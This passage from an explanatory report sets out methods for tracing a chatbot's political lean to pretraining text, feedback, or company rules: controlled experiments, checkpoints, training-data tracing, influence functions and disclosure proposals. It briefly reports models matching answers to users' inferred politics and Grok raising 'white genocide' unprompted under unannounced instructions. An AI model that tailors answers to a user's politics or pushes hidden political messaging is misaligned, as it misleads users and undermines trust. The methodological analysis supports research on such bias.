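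| Ask about topics the rules never mention | A weaker lean | A lean as strong as on other topics | A lean on some of them, with no clear pattern |
| Compare rival companies' models | Leans differ as the companies' aims differ | Leans are alike where the training text is alike | Leans are alike where the feedback is alike |

Each of these tests has exceptions, so one result alone proves little. If xAI rewrote Grok's pretraining text, as Musk proposed, any value it imposed that way would already be present in the base model. An imposed value could also spread to topics the rules never mention, since Liu and colleagues found that training models on one set of survey questions changed their answers to others. But a lean that appears in the base model, persists when the annotators change and varies with the language is hard to explain as anything except an inherited pattern.

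Some tests are more informative in combination. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, compared models from different makers in both Chinese and English. The models described subjects in the Chinese government's terms in 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of answers to English ones. Every model shifted in the same direction, and the shift was nearly the same size across model families. Companies with different rules would be unlikely to produce such similar shifts by choice, so the Chinese text they all train on is a better explanation.

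If training text causes the lean, the lean should be stronger in languages where governments write more of the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, so Uyghur would be a good language to test. Finding the same lean in two languages is less informative, because training text in one language can affect answers in another. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese state media, its answers in other languages changed too, most of all in languages with similar writing systems.

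### An invented two-by-two experiment

Varying both the base model and the feedback in one experiment shows how much each one affects a chatbot's lean. For example, researchers could take two base models, X and Y, and train one copy of each on feedback set P and another on feedback set Q. They would then measure the share of political answers from each of the four trained models that take the left's side.

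| | Feedback P | Feedback Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model X | 70% | 52% | 61% |
| Base model Y | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| Average | 68% | 50% | 59% |

Changing the feedback from Q to P adds 18 points, and changing the base model from Y to X adds 4. These effects explain why the four chatbots differ from one another but not why they average 59%, so they don't show that feedback caused most of the lean.

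At least two explanations fit all four results exactly:

| Explanation | X before feedback | Y before feedback | Effect of P | Effect of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both base models learned a lean from similar text | 61% | 57% | +9 | −9 |
| The base models were balanced on average | 52% | 48% | +18 | 0 |

In the first case, text that both base models were trained on produced the 59% average, and the two sets of feedback shifted answers in opposite directions. In the second, pretraining left no overall lean and P added one. The first case is plausible because Ceron and colleagues found nearly the same political stances in pretraining corpora from different teams. Replacing X with Y would then change the model but hardly change the politics of its training text.

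Questioning X and Y before feedback may not settle the matter, because base models don't give reliable answers to political questions. For a better test, researchers could build a third base model, Z, from the same kind of text as X but with equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning material, then train one copy on P and another on Q. If the first explanation is right, Z should start at about 50%, and its copies should end at 59% with P and 41% with Q, an average of 50%. If the second is right, balancing the text should make little difference, and the two copies should still average about 59%.

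Nobody has run this test on a large commercial model. Waight and colleagues call changing a large model's training data the ideal experiment, but companies keep their training details private, and training many models from scratch on different mixtures of data costs too much. The researchers instead added text to an existing model.

The 18-point figure depends on how different P and Q are. Two sets of feedback from similar annotators might have produced a difference of only 2 points. The figure is also an average, which can hide an uneven effect. If feedback P had added 30 points to X and 6 to Y, the average would still be 18, but the effect of the feedback would depend heavily on the base model.

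Chance may also explain part of the 4-point difference between the base models. With 1,000 answers from each chatbot, the margin of error is about 3 points, not counting the variation from training the same model twice.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment with this design, but studied errors of reasoning instead of politics. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, and repeated every combination three times with different random seeds (numbers that set the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples). The repeats were necessary because some biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another.

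Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are completely separate. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases, and they found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that others had trained.

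Both scores are low, so even the better grouping leaves much of the variation unexplained. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their pretraining text. Neither instruction dataset was designed to teach or remove these biases. Feedback that addresses a subject directly can have a much larger effect, as the controlled experiments on abortion and immigration showed.

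### Saved checkpoints

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Asking every checkpoint the same questions shows when a lean appears. For example, if the share of left-leaning answers jumps during supervised fine-tuning, preference training, which comes later, can't have caused the jump.

Few companies publish enough checkpoints to trace a lean to its source. Of the three model families that Ceron and colleagues studied, only Olmo 3 had both intermediate checkpoints and public post-training data. Its checkpoints all took the same side on the eight policy issues and differed only in how strongly they took it, though the base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the issues. This suggests that post-training mostly strengthened or revealed a lean that was already there, although answers from base models call for the usual caution.

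Checkpoints saved within a single stage can reveal more. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examines reward models saved every 1,000 steps. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the model built on Gemma raised its scores for individualistic words such as "choice" and lowered them for words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The model built on Llama raised its scores for "families" and "marriages". The finished models still disagreed, and only the earlier checkpoints show that the feedback had brought them closer together.

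A series of checkpoints can't show which part of a stage caused a change. Each stage also starts from the model the previous one produced, so the same data might have affected another model differently. To find the cause, a developer could go back to the last checkpoint before the jump, remove the suspected material, such as the examples about immigration, and repeat the stage. If the jump disappears, that material was needed to produce it.

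### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach starts with an answer and looks for its sources in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for models from the Allen Institute for AI. The tool matches the answer's words against about 3.2 billion documents from every stage of training, in an average of 4.5 seconds.

OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of the answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It does this quickly because its index lists the text from every starting point in alphabetical order, so finding a phrase is like finding a word in a dictionary. It then keeps the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the question and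 answer.

In one of the developers' examples, the tool matched a step in a mathematical solution to a post-training document. For a political answer, the most useful match would be an unusual phrase that appears only in post-training data. If a chatbot's stock sentence about immigration appeared in the SFT examples but nowhere in the pretraining text, the SFT examples would be its likely source.

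Most political phrases, however, are common and appear on both sides of a debate. A search for "a nation of immigrants" would find articles that use the phrase approvingly and articles that attack it. The tool's developers warn against treating the documents it retrieves as causes of the answer.

Rewording also makes text harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, and on passages of more than 15 tokens OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival tool at ranking the true source first. A familiar argument that a chatbot had put in its own words would probably be just as hard to trace.

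Influence functions don't depend on matching words. They estimate how an answer would change if the developer removed one document and trained the model again. The influence of document d on answer a is

I(d, a) = g_a · H⁻¹ · g_d,

where g_d is a list showing how the model's error on the document would change with each of its internal numbers, and g_a is the same for the answer. H describes how those changes interact across the training data as a whole. Roughly speaking, a document has a high influence if learning to predict it would also make the model more likely to give the answer.

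Calculating H exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers approximate it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) did this for a model with 8 billion internal numbers and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. The researchers then trained the model for one more step on each of the passages with the highest influence on a factual answer, and checked whether the answer became more likely.

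This method found the passages that affected the model most, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential passages only made a name or a type of answer more familiar. Similarly, the documents that most shaped a chatbot's answer on immigration might not mention immigration, and a researcher who counted only articles on the subject would miss them.

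Influence function scores may not be reliable. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly on several tasks, and suggested that earlier successes owed more to the choice of examples than to accurate calculation. In *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues ran a stricter test. They removed every sentence that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, trained a second model on the rest, and confirmed that it had not learned the pattern or fact. They then checked whether influence functions would have identified the removed sentences. The highest-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but many did not contain the pattern or fact.

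A political lean is probably harder to trace than a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns and facts that a model would plausibly learn from specific sentences. A lean may instead come from millions of documents that each have almost no effect but together produce it. Influence functions estimate the effect of one document at a time, so they can miss this combined effect.

Tracing is therefore most useful for finding training documents that might cause a lean. A researcher could estimate which documents push a model toward an answer for limits on immigration rather than against them, look for what those documents have in common, and then train a model without that whole group to test whether it caused the lean.

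### Comparing answers with written rules

Researchers can also compare a chatbot's answers with its company's published rules, which requires no access to the model's training. If a lean breaks the rules, that is some evidence that the company didn't want it. If the lean matches a rule, the rule may have caused it, but the model may have leaned that way before anyone wrote the rule.

Published rules also have gaps. Timoneda notes that neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's account of even-handedness explains how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. The rules he examined don't prescribe this difference, so it looks more like a side effect than a value the developer imposed. It could also come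 partly from pretraining, since Perez and colleagues found that models matched users' politics even without RLHF.

Timoneda thinks rules control what a model says in a direct answer better than they control which users get one. A user who receives a refusal can't know that somebody with different politics received an answer. Such differences appear only when a researcher compares many conversations, so a company could overlook them even if it follows its own rules closely.

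The comparison also assumes that the company uses the rules it publishes. This isn't always so, since xAI gave Grok instructions it hadn't announced.

### Testing before and after a change

When a change to a chatbot has a known date, researchers can test its effect more directly by asking the same questions before and after the change and comparing the answers. This works best when only one thing changes, as when the New York Times varied Grok's system prompt and kept everything else the same.

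A new release usually changes many things at once. Timoneda ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position, it accommodated both sides, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberals, averaging between 3.9 and 4.7 with them, but it still accommodated conservatives, averaging 0.83 with the most strongly conservative users.

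Counting refusals as neutral answers with a score of 5 would have hidden most of this change, because the overall average then moves only from 5.10 to 4.72. As Timoneda says, even the full results show that Grok changed but "not why". xAI could have changed the training text, the feedback, the rules or all of them between the two releases, and it may not have intended the result.

Something outside the model can also change between the two dates, such as the news or the AI judge that scores the answers. A second model that stayed the same can serve as a control. Suppose, in another invented example, that a company replaces its annotator guidelines in June, and its chatbot's share of left-only answers then falls from 60% to 45%. Over the same period, the unchanged model falls from 55% to 50% on the same test. The best estimate of the effect is then

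(60 − 45) − (55 − 50) = 10 points,

rather than 15. Several measurements before June would show whether the chatbot had already been moving in that direction.

Researchers who want to compare releases of a model have to plan ahead, because companies withdraw old ones. Timoneda could compare the two releases only because he had saved his earlier conversations, and nobody can query Grok 3 any longer.

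### Cause and intent

Even a perfect experiment can show only what caused a lean, not whether the developer intended it. Suppose the company in the two-by-two example used feedback Q until March and then switched to P. The experiment would show that the switch moved the answers 18 points to the left. The company might have switched because it wanted that result, or because P was cheaper and improved answers about mathematics. The chatbot would give the same answers either way, but only the first reason would clearly make the switch the intentional encoding that the US order forbids.

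Swapping annotators narrows the possible sources of a lean somewhat. If two politically different groups follow the same guidelines and produce the same lean, the guidelines are a likelier cause than the annotators' opinions. If the lean changes with the group, the guidelines probably left room for the annotators' opinions. But a company could have hired one group because of its politics, and no test of the model would reveal that.

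To show that the company wanted the lean, a researcher needs documents, testimony or a close match between the answers and a specific instruction. Documents can be as explicit as China's content rules. Testimony is harder to weigh because an employee may know about only one part of the training.

A match between an instruction and a chatbot's answer is stronger evidence if the instruction is specific. Grok's unprompted replies about "white genocide" would have been very unlikely without an instruction to raise the subject. An instruction to be kind is much weaker evidence for the source of a lean on immigration, because most ways of following it have nothing to do with immigration.

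A convincing case that a company imposed a lean needs evidence both that the company wanted it and that something the company did produced it. Evidence of intent isn't enough. A company might write a rule that favors one party and largely fail to train its model to follow it, while the model leans towards that party anyway because of its pretraining text.

### What outsiders can test, and what they would need

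Outsiders can see only a closed model's answers, but they can vary the question, the language, the user's apparent politics and, through the API, the system prompt. They can also repeat the test at each release and compare models from rival companies. This lets them run about half of the tests in the table of predictions, but not those that require access to the base model or the annotators, which are the most useful for separating inherited patterns from side effects.

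Four disclosures would help. The first is the base model, ideally with checkpoints from each later stage. Outsiders could then find out when the lean appeared and run their own two-by-two experiments with different feedback. A company that doesn't want to give its base model to competitors could let researchers query it through an API. They could then test when the lean appeared, but they couldn't run the experiments. Ceron and colleagues ask companies to document what the training text contains, but not to make it politically balanced, which they consider probably unattainable.

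Annotator guidelines would show what the company asked for. They are most useful with their dates and earlier versions, which let researchers match each revision to a change in the answers. For models that learn from AI feedback, researchers would instead need the name of the judge model and its instructions.

Samples of preference data would show what the annotators or AI judges rewarded, which may differ from the guidelines. The samples would need to focus on politics. In Olmo 3's DPO data, Ceron and colleagues classified only about 2.3% of documents as left-leaning or right-leaning. A random sample of 1,000 comparisons from similar data would include about 23 political ones, and if annotators preferred the left-leaning answer in 60% of those, the margin of error would be about 20 points. With 1,000 political comparisons, it would be about 3 points. Anonymous annotator IDs, like those in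 MultiPref, would also show whether a few people were responsible for the pattern.

The last is a log of changes to the model, its rules and its system prompt, with the date and purpose of each. xAI's promise to publish Grok's system prompts covers part of this. Companies would also need to keep old versions available for testing. Timoneda suggests that companies report, for each release, how often the model answers political questions and whether its answers depend on the user's politics.

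The base model and the preference data would be the best evidence of what caused a lean, and the guidelines and the log would be the best evidence of whether the company wanted it. The log is the easiest of the four to make misleading, because a company that expects outsiders to read it can describe a political change as an improvement in quality.
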